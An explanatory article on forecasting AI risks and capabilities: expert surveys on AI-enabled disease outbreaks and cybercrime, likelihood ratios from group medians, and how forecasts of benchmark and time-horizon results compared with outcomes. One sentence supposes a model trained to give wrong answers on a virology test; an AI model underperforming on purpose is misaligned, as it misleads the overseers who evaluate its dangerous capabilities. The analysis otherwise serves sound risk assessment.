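Parry and colleagues also asked each person for the probability that humans would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 people answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

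Nearly half the forecasters kept their estimate, which is not necessarily a mistake. Someone who had predicted the trial well had little to learn from it, and eight of the 15 most accurate forecasters kept their estimate. Someone who thought the main danger came from states or laboratory accidents also had little reason to change. Parry and colleagues found that people lowered their forecasts of what novices could do by much more than their forecasts of an outbreak, which makes sense because novices' skill is only one of the links between AI and an outbreak.

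The forecasters had also said what they would estimate after other results. If a 2026 repeat of the trial found that 25% of participants succeeded with newer models and only 5% without them, the median estimate of the probability of an outbreak would be 0.7%. If half the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%, compared with 0.3% if only 5% did.

The real trial's result was closest to the 5% case. The group's stated figure for that case was 0.3%, the same as its starting median, which implied that such a poor result wouldn't reassure it. The result did reassure the group slightly, and its actual figure was 0.2%. The gap of 0.1 percentage points between the stated and actual figures is small in absolute terms, but it is as large as the entire change.

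There are several reasons not to read much into this gap. People giving such low probabilities tend to use round numbers. In a footnote, Parry and colleagues note that one median is 0.2% for all 77 people but 0.3% for the 65 who answered twice, so leaving out 12 people can shift the median as much as the trial did. The forecasters also saw one another's predictions before they answered again, which may explain some of the increases. A quarter of them had first given 0.005% or less, and someone that far below the median might well raise their estimate after seeing it. The hypothetical results included some for newer models, so they don't correspond exactly to a trial from 2025.

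Checking whether people followed their plans would require comparing each person's second estimate with the figure they had given for the nearest hypothetical result. Parry and colleagues report medians and the number of people who moved in each direction, which show only that the group moved modestly in a sensible direction.

A repeat of the study would be a more informative test. After learning the results, the median forecaster expected 7% of the language-model group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. A result of 25% would therefore be a large surprise, and chance alone would almost never produce it in a group of 77 if the true rate were 7%. If it happened, these forecasters could compare what they then believed with the 0.7% figure they already have on record.

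### Cybercrime losses under slow and rapid progress

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a standing group that FRI surveys in waves. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. In Wave 9, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, FRI asked about major risks, including the cybercrime losses that victims report to the FBI. Participants gave separate forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers by 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

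The table shows the median expert's forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. For comparison, the last column shows what reported losses would be if they kept growing at about 27% a year, the rate at which they rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025.

| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | Growth since 2022 continues |
|---|---|---|---|
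| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $26 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $42 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $86 billion |

Forecast cybercrime losses in 2031 are 52% higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. But even in the rapid scenario, the median expert expects losses to grow by only about 22% a year, more slowly than they did between 2022 and 2025. It is strange to expect cybercrime to grow more slowly alongside AI that outperforms the best humans than it did alongside the chatbots of recent years, even though growth may well slow as the total gets larger and defenders would have better AI too.

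This also makes the total a poor indicator, because losses of $70 billion in 2031 might only mean that an old trend had slowed a little. By then, people will be able to tell whether AI progress was rapid without crime figures.

The figures mostly measure fraud. According to a summary by daily.dev, the FBI's report for 2025 attributes 85% of losses to traditional cons carried out online. It attributes $893 million, about 4% of the total, to AI, although the FBI thinks victims under-report AI's involvement. The two scenarios differ by $24 billion in 2031, which is 27 times the losses attributed to AI in 2025. Many of the experts expected deepfakes and personalised messages to drive the increase. Their forecasts are therefore relevant to judging AI-enabled scams, but they give our researcher almost no evidence about whether AI agents will carry out a billion-dollar break-in.

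Wave 9 also included questions about larger disasters. The median expert gave a 62% probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event occurred, experts thought there was a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. The definition includes accidents, so the 62% is not an estimate for AI-enabled attacks. Forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and less often the deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

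FRI also asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. With slow progress, the median expert put the probability at 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050. With rapid progress, the probabilities were 1% and 5%.

### The strength of evidence that these answers imply

The forecasts translate directly into likelihood ratios, except for the cybercrime forecasts, which are amounts of money. Each ratio in the table is the odds after a result divided by the odds before it, using the group medians. The baseline in the last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

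| Result | Harm | Before | After | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models match the top virology team | Epidemic in 2028 | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5.1 |
| Active Site trial finds no significant uplift (actual result) | Outbreak in 2028 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.67 |
| Repeat trial finds fivefold uplift | Outbreak in 2028 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.3 |
| Half of participants complete the core tasks | Outbreak in 2028 | 0.3% | 1.3% | 4.4 |
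| AI progress is rapid | AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.3% | 1% | 3.4 |

A ratio of 5 implies a strong link between the result of a written test and the risk of an epidemic. Suppose an expert had thought there was a 5% chance that models would match the virologists by early 2026. For his estimate of the chance of an epidemic in 2028 to rise from 0.3% to 1.5%, he must think that models would have matched them in 25% of the futures with an epidemic that year and in just under 5% of the futures without one. Yet the 0.3% presumably includes laboratory accidents and attacks by states, many of which would have little to do with how well a chatbot answers questions about virology.

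The table also seems to have the evidence in the wrong order. A trial with people is closer to real harm than an exam, but experts treated the exam result as stronger evidence than a fivefold uplift among novices in a laboratory. This may be because different panels judged the two results. The panel that judged the exam result may also have reacted to the pace of progress that the result implied. Most of its members expected models to reach that level after 2030, so a pass by early 2026 would have meant that AI was progressing much faster than they thought.

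The ratio of 0.67 for the actual trial may also be too strong. It matches the earlier ratio for whether models double novices' odds of success, but an outbreak is several steps further away. If the median forecaster's 0.3% adds up separate sources of risk, and the trial affected only the risk from novices with AI, that risk must have been at least a third of the total for the estimate to fall to 0.2%. Some people believe it was, but that leaves less room for risk from states, skilled individuals and accidents than many biosecurity experts would accept.

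Someone who started at 0.3% and applied the ratios for the two results that actually occurred would rise to 1.5% after the virology test and fall to 1.0% after the trial. But the two results aren't separate evidence. Participants in the trial had access to o3, the model that had matched the virologists, so the trial also gave evidence about whether a high score on that test means real help for novices. Someone who had moved to 1.5% because they thought it did should probably have fallen below 1.0% after the trial.

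### Why group medians can break the rules

All of these ratios come from group medians, which can break the laws of probability even when each person's own forecasts follow them. The three invented forecasters below each think a model has a 50% chance of passing a test.

| Forecaster | Credence now | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 7% | 1% |
| B | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| C | 6% | 7% | 5% |
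| Median | 5% | 7% | 5% |

Each forecaster's current credence is the average of the two later ones, as it should be. But the group's median would rise after a pass and would not fall after a failure, and no coherent person could plan to update that way. The stated updates in the Active Site survey follow the same pattern, starting at 0.3%, staying there after a poor result and rising after better ones. We can't tell from the medians whether any individual made that mistake.

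The problem arises because each median may come from a different expert. The ratio of 5 for the virology test might therefore not be the ratio that any of the 46 experts would give. Multiplying medians is no more reliable. Multiplying the experts' median of 62% for a major AI-driven event by their one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031 gives about 16%, but the median answer might have been quite different if FRI had asked for that probability directly.

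The medians are sometimes consistent with each other. For an AI-related catastrophe, FRI's September 2026 post gives unconditional medians of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the first figure would imply a 24% chance of rapid progress and the second a 25% chance. This is encouraging, but the medians could agree even if many individual answers were inconsistent.

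Using the mean would fix the table above, because all three forecasters give a pass the same probability. If they didn't, the means could break the rule too. When people disagree by large factors, a few high estimates can also largely determine the mean. This would happen in the Active Site survey, where the middle half of the initial estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

A median also doesn't show how unsure each expert is. Two panels could both have a median of 0.3% even if everyone in one was confident and everyone in the other was guessing. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed LEAP's forecasts and found that roughly half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

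### Why a test score is not a cause

In the virology result, the 1.2 percentage points are the amount by which experts said they would raise their estimate of the risk if models passed the test, not the amount of risk that the pass itself would cause. If models match top virologists by early 2026, AI is also advancing quickly in other fields, downloadable models are improving and more people are using AI for technical work. All of this would raise an expert's estimate, whether or not knowledge of virology was the main danger.

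If a developer removed virology from its training data and its next model failed the test, the risk would fall only by as much as that knowledge had contributed to the 1.2 points. If the developer instead trained the model to give wrong answers on the test, the risk wouldn't fall at all.

The forecast drop from 1.25% to 0.4% may not be the effect of the safeguards, although forecasts about safeguards look more causal because a government could choose to adopt them. Countries that pass screening laws might also be taking other precautions, which would make the laws look more effective than they are. Or they might be reacting to a frightening incident, which would make the laws look less effective. To estimate the effect of a law, survey respondents would have to imagine two worlds that were the same until the law passed in one of them.

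*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* directly models how AI's help to novices would lead to attacks. It estimates the yearly risk at 0.15%, rising to 1.0% if AI increases novices' ability by ten percentage points. The inputs are uncertain, but the estimate describes the effect of that help, and a laboratory trial can measure the ability it depends on.

People can still use the experts' conditional forecasts to decide what to believe about AI-enabled attacks, but not which policy to adopt. The forecasts would be more informative if survey organisers asked each expert for four numbers: the probability of a "yes" result, their current credence, and their credences after a "yes" and after a "no". The organisers could then point out inconsistencies in time for the experts to correct them, and ask the same experts the same questions once the result arrived.

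Frequent forecasting is a lot to ask of busy experts, but AI models can do it routinely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard on which several frontier models forecast catastrophic risks every week, including how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. FRI says that the best models now approach superforecasters' accuracy, although no one can yet check this for catastrophes. With weekly forecasts, anyone could compare a model's forecast conditional on a result with its forecast a week after the result arrived. But if FRI had switched to a newer model in between, the comparison would have the same weakness as a repeat survey answered by different people.

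## How forecasts of AI capability have compared with results

Two of the forecasts described so far were badly wrong. Forecasters underestimated models on the virology test and overestimated them in Active Site's trial. The researcher needs to know which error is more common, because her plan gives a downloadable model a 50% chance of passing the range test. If forecasters usually underestimate new models, that figure is probably too low.

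### Steinhardt's contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, opened a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) compares the first year's forecasts with the results.

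The best-known of the four benchmarks were MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The best model scored 6.9% on MATH when the forecasting contest opened. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. They had considered both results extremely unlikely. AI also improved somewhat faster than they expected on a video benchmark, but somewhat slower on a test of how well models handle images altered to fool them.

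Unlucky timing made the MATH error look worse. A new model, Minerva, raised the highest score from about 7% to 50.3%, and its developers published the result on the day the forecasts fell due. If they had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. But timing doesn't explain the whole error. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record, to predict the MATH score in 2026, and they gave only about a 25% chance to a score above 50%.

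Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts. His *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports that the best MATH score had reached 69.6% by June 2023, slightly below his median forecast, while the best MMLU score was somewhat above his median for that benchmark. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did. The contest's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU, although they had an extra month of information and could have read Steinhardt's predictions.

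### Recent results that came sooner than expected

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel to forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert's forecasts as 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, almost five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

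The error looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader of FRI's post pointed out that the section had only 15 problems at the time, so GPT-5.2 had solved five and the experts had expected about two. A model that could solve 14% of such problems in the long run would get at least five of 15 right about 5% of the time. The question was about the best score by any model, and developers release many models, so the chance that at least one would do this well by luck is higher than 5%.

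FRI's panel also forecast METR's 80% time horizon for software tasks. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This already exceeded the public's median forecast. The experts' median would be about right only if the record rose by no more than about 18 minutes in the remaining seven and a half months.

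AISI measures a similar time horizon for cyber tasks, which is closer to the researcher's question. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* repeated that figure. By February 2026 AISI had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which raised the implied yearly growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) then reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends.

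AISI says its curve is a fit to past results, not a prediction, but anyone who had used it to forecast would have underestimated later results twice. Leaving out any single model moves the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited how much text the model could process on each. AISI could therefore tell that the model had beaten the trend, but not by how much.

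### Results that came later than expected

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes superhuman at everything later that year. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that AI advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace in 2025. At that rate, a year of predicted progress takes about 18 months.

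The scenario's accuracy varied widely between measures. It predicted that models would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025, but the best score by then was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, while its annualised revenue of about $20 billion was slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The speedup that AI gives to AI research was well behind the forecast, largely because the forecasters had overestimated it at the start. AI Futures Project concedes in reply to a reader that this initial overestimate arguably makes the grade too harsh.

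The 65% also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged within categories before combining them. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%. Coding time horizons were at 104% of the predicted pace when compared with a trajectory from the group's model, and at 66% when compared with the trajectory the group originally published, which contained an error.

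By August the group's estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Some of that rise may be because the group stopped grading several older predictions. Its largest error was about how much the public would worry about AI, as results from the survey meant to measure this had barely changed.

*AI 2027* described faster progress than some of its forecasters thought likely. In the scenario, AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027, but Eli Lifland, one of its authors, gave a median estimate of 2030. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would reach a slightly weaker milestone in mid-2027. Progress could therefore be slower than in the scenario and still much faster than Lifland expected, so falling short of the scenario does not show that the forecasters expected too much.

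*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, has a mixed record too. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) judges three of its main predictions to be on track, four unsettled, and one clearly wrong: that open-source models would fade. Anyone who relied on that prediction would have underestimated the danger from downloadable models, even though the essay as a whole predicted very fast progress.

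Some forecasters pushed back their dates in 2025. Metaculus users did so for "weakly general AI" between 2025 and 2026. After the release of GPT-5, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. These changes show that recent progress had disappointed forecasters, but the earlier forecasts haven't failed, because their dates haven't arrived. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), however, two forecasters shortened their estimate of the doubling time for METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 months in one case and 4.5 in the other, because AI had improved at coding faster than they expected.

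### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The largest comparison is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covers forecasts that 169 experts and superforecasters made between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of their questions had answers.

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* looks at four AI results: scores on MATH, MMLU and a reading test, and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, experts had given these outcomes a probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. For the gold medal, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, experts had given a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%.

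Over all 38 questions, including those on climate and nuclear weapons, superforecasters and the other group were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. Both groups also overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and they expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did.

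Steinhardt also ranked the tournament's experts above its superforecasters on MATH and MMLU, but he had to judge them against later Metaculus forecasts because nobody had asked them about 2023. The experts may have ranked higher only because they had heard about Minerva in time. A year earlier, he had thought experts were the worse group, based on hallway conversations. He suspects they did better in 2023 partly because people think harder when they make a formal forecast with money attached, which is a good reason to give an expert's casual remarks less weight.

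By 2026, superforecasters no longer always expected slower progress than experts. In the LEAP survey, the median superforecaster expected a model to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the public. The public also gave the lowest forecast of the three groups for the time horizon at the end of 2026, and a model has already exceeded it.

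### Test scores and effects in the world

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses predictions by 421 people, most of whom expected very fast progress. About a third also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
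| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
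| Americans who call technology the top national problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The last column allows a comparison between errors in different units, such as 20 points on Cybench and $14 billion in revenue. If forecasters judge their uncertainty well, 80% of their ranges should contain the result. On average, 81% did for the five benchmarks and 65% did for the two real-world questions. (Epoch raised the OSWorld result after publication, so that row's percentage may refer to a lower score.) Forecasters were therefore overconfident about real-world effects, although two questions are very little evidence. The errors on those two questions went in opposite directions, with revenue almost double the forecast and public concern less than a third of it.

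Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological, chemical and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high". The median forecast was a 30% chance, and OpenAI did raise the rating. Epoch treats this as evidence that people underestimated how much models help non-experts. It is weak evidence, because events with a 30% chance happen often and developers sometimes adopt such ratings only as a precaution.

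The Cybench result is the more worrying one for someone judging cyberattacks. Forecasters underestimated scores on it more than on any other benchmark, and some of their stated reasons for forecasting low scores were about companies, not models. They expected developers to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny.

### Why forecasters get it wrong

People may extend a trend in a straight line when it is really exponential. If a time horizon was half an hour four months ago and is one hour now, adding half an hour every four months gives 2.5 hours in a year, but doubling every four months gives eight. The LEAP forecasts fit this explanation. AISI calculated that METR's 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.2 months, which would take it from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to about six hours by the end of the year. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implies a doubling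 time of about seven months. They may have extended a straight line, or they may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, and we can't tell which from the medians.

Forecasts that assume exponential growth can also be too low. AISI fitted an exponential curve, but its forecast was still too low because the rate of growth had changed. Many of the people who underestimated revenue had also assumed exponential growth, expecting revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Still, a crude extrapolation is hard to beat. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

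There is better evidence that forecasters start from an outdated picture of what AI can do. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters were 95% sure that MATH scores would still be below 55% in 2024. Minerva reached 50% at around the time they answered, and they raised their forecasts sharply in the later stage. The virology test is an even clearer case, because a model had already passed it when most forecasters thought a pass was years away. On the revenue question, an outdated starting point explains only part of the error. The question gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was partly four months old, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, and the same growth from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion, removing around 40% of the error.

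Benchmark design is another cause, because designers want tests that current models fail. Scores therefore start near zero, which makes the test look harder than it is. A low score on a new benchmark is poor evidence that progress will be slow. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. According to a reader of Steinhardt's first report, the best score on LAMBADA, an older language test, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. On FrontierMath, the record rose from 2% to about 25% within a month of the benchmark's release.

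Forecasters can also overestimate progress. Some argued that SWE-bench Verified scores would soon approach 90% because benchmarks usually saturate quickly once scores start to climb. The best score stopped at 81%, and Epoch isn't sure why.

Finally, surprising successes are easier to remember. One reader of Steinhardt's first report wrote that it had made them feel more "doomy" than any other post on the site that year, "perhaps for no particularly good reason". The report also included a test on which AI improved more slowly than forecast, which hardly anyone remembers. The LiveCodeBench result may also have received more attention because it was surprising, since FRI chose it as the first highlight from a much longer survey.

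We can check for selective memory by counting every question in a set fixed beforehand. Results exceeded the median forecast on seven of the nine benchmarks in Steinhardt's contest (four) and the 2025 survey (five), though two of the seven differences were tiny. The famous cases make the tendency for results to exceed forecasts look stronger than it is, but it remains when we count the others.

### One surprise and a run of surprises

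If forecasters have no bias, half of all results should be above their median forecast, so one high result is very little evidence of bias. If their errors were also independent, at least seven of nine results would be above the median about 9% of the time.

Suppose the researcher starts with a credence of 30% that forecasters are biased, meaning that 80% of results exceed their median. One high result has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and raises her credence to 41%. Seven high results out of nine have a likelihood ratio of about 4.3 and raise it to 65%. But the nine results aren't independent. MATH and MMLU scores rose together because the same kind of language model had improved, and the same models set several of the records in 2025. Her credence should therefore end up between 41% and 65%.

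Redwood Research's blog had found AI progress disappointing in 2025. Its later post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes how models released in late 2025 and early 2026 changed its author's view. Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 were both much better than expected, but this alone changed his view only a little, because some models are bound to be large jumps. His view changed more when Opus 4.6 was again better than expected.

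Forecasters can also overcorrect for a bias. Before OpenAI announced o3, the median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% below the eventual result. Among people who answered after the announcement, the median was about 10% above the result. The person who wrote Epoch's analysis overestimated by more, expecting the score to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year.

The researcher could reasonably raise her probability that downloadable models will be able to run long intrusions from 50% to 65%. That would make a pass on the range test 60% likely, but in her network it would raise her probability of a billion-dollar attack only from 4% to 4.9%. She keeps 50% because nearly all the underestimates were on tests where nobody was resisting, and her indicator requires defenders who respond.

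## Forecasting a trend that has already outrun forecasts

The researcher's credence of 4% depends partly on the 50% chance she gives a downloadable model of passing the range test. If she raised that chance to 80% and kept her planned figures of 6% after a pass and 2% after a failure, her credence would become:

0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 2% = 5.2%

She should make this change without waiting for the result. Her figure for "untested" would also rise to 5.2%. If she instead became 80% confident that downloadable models will have the underlying ability, her network would give 5.8%.

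She therefore needs a forecast of how quickly models will improve, and forecasters have more often guessed too low than too high.

### Extending a trend

The simplest method assumes that a quantity such as the time horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate:

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

H0 is the current level, t is the time that passes and d is the doubling time. If the horizon is 2 hours now and doubles every four months, it will be 2 × 2³ = 16 hours in a year.

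In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, used her blog, Planned Obsolescence, to predict the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile was 15 and her 80th was about 40. Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at the time, with 4 hours and 49 minutes. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and Cotra added a few hours because recent growth might have been faster.

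The table applies the formula to different doubling times over the period from Opus 4.5's release in late November 2025 to the end of 2026, about 400 days. The 212-day figure comes from AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months*, and Redwood Research gave the next two in August 2025. METR (2026) published the last two on 29 January, two weeks after Cotra made her forecast.

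| Results used to fit the trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 18 hours |
| 2024 only | 185 days | 22 hours |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 38 hours |
| Since 2024, METR's old tasks | 109 days | 61 hours |
| Since 2024, METR's new tasks | 89 days | 109 hours |

The answers in the table differ by up to a factor of six, although all of them are based on METR's tests. A trend fitted to a short period reflects a change of pace sooner, but it includes fewer models, so one unusual release can distort it. Cotra's median implies a doubling time of about 170 days, a reasonable compromise between the figures available to her.

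The last two rows cover the same years, so the difference between them comes from how METR measured the models. METR changed its set of tasks and re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models.

An error in the doubling time matters more the further ahead the forecast goes, whereas an error in the starting level changes every forecast by the same factor. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10% error in the doubling time still matters over 400 days, because a true value between 80 and 98 days would put the table's last figure anywhere from about 80 to 155 hours.

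### What to change after a surprise

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR soon estimated that the newer model had a time horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra abandoned her month-old forecast. She now expected a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year, if a horizon that long could be measured.

This was a large revision after one result. Starting from 12 hours in early February, the slow trend, which doubles every 212 days, leads to 35 hours by the end of the year, and the fast trend, which doubles every 89 days, leads to 157. Reaching 100 hours requires a doubling at least every 108 days. The new measurement alone didn't justify the revision, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A model released at that time would have been expected to reach about 6 hours on the slow trend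 and about 9 on the fast one, and both values fall within that interval. On a rough calculation, a result of 12 hours was only about twice as probable on the fast trend as on the slow one.

Cotra gave other reasons on Planned Obsolescence (2026). METR's set had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. AI agents had also written a browser and a C compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months, though the results had flaws and the agents had very precise instructions. With ten months left in the year, she no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of it.

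Moving the median, as Cotra did, makes sense if a surprising result shows that growth is faster than the forecaster thought or that the starting point was out of date. If the result might be a fluke, widening the range is better. Cotra's original range of 15 to 40 hours spanned a factor of 2.7, while METR's uncertainty about Opus 4.6 alone, converted to a 60% range like hers, spans a factor of about three. In hindsight, her range left almost no room for uncertainty about future growth.

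A forecaster who can't tell which trend is right can give weight to several. Suppose the probability that the horizon exceeds 40 hours by the end of the year is 5% on the slow trend and 90% on the fast one. With equal weights, the overall probability is 47.5%. If the new result makes the fast trend twice as likely as the slow one, it rises to 62%. Averaging the probabilities is better than averaging the predicted hours, which would give a figure that neither trend predicts.

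The last option is to change the measure. Cotra doubts that time horizons mean much beyond a few weeks of work. Teams routinely split up year-long projects in a way that wouldn't be useful for a one-hour debugging job. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks and hand work to one another, they might make progress on projects of any size, and the measured horizon would rise sharply. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months.

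Horizons also vary greatly with the type of task. In early 2026 Redwood Research estimated that the 50% horizon was about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's tasks. The earlier forecast was four times longer. Agents do well on such tasks because they can test their work and fix mistakes. An attack on a company partly fits this description, since an agent can easily tell whether it has gained administrator control. But a mistake can alert the defenders, and the agent may not get another try.

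### Correcting for one's own past errors

People who have made several forecasts of the same kind can use their errors to adjust the next one. They should measure the errors on a logarithmic scale, so that a forecast that was half the result and one that was double it cancel out:

error = log₂(result / forecast)

corrected forecast = new forecast × 2^(average error)

Suppose actual time horizons were 2, 1.5 and 1 times what someone predicted in his last three forecasts. Measured in doublings, his errors are 1, 0.58 and 0, with an average of 0.53, so he should multiply his next forecast by about 1.44. A forecast of 24 hours becomes 35 hours. Three errors are not much evidence of a lasting bias, so he might correct for only half the average error, which gives 29 hours.

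This method overcorrects when the cause of an old error no longer applies. Cotra predicted that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would be about $17 billion in December 2025. It was $30.5 billion, an error of 0.84 doublings. Like other forecasters, she had started from a figure that was too low. The same growth from the correct figure would have given $24 billion, an error of 0.33 doublings. Her forecast for December 2026 was $110 billion. Correcting for the whole error would raise it to $197 billion, while correcting only for the 0.33 that the starting figure didn't cause would raise it to $139 billion. The smaller correction is better because her new forecast doesn't start from the old baseline.

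The method also overcorrects if the forecaster has already adjusted the forecast, as Cotra had when she raised her median to 24 hours, or if one unexpectedly good model caused several of the errors.

Correcting for past errors can make a forecast worse. Cotra had overestimated AI's 2025 scores on every benchmark she forecast except FrontierMath. If she had corrected for those errors in January 2026, she would have lowered her forecast of 24 hours just before a result suggested it was too low.

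### When a test runs out of hard tasks

METR times skilled people on each task and fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to how long the task took them. This works only if the model fails enough of the long tasks to show where its ability ends.

Opus 4.6 failed too few of METR's tasks to pin down the upper end of its time horizon. The interval extends 2.3 times below the estimate but 5.5 times above it. Human completion times for the long tasks were also more often guesses. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable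 with its current tasks.

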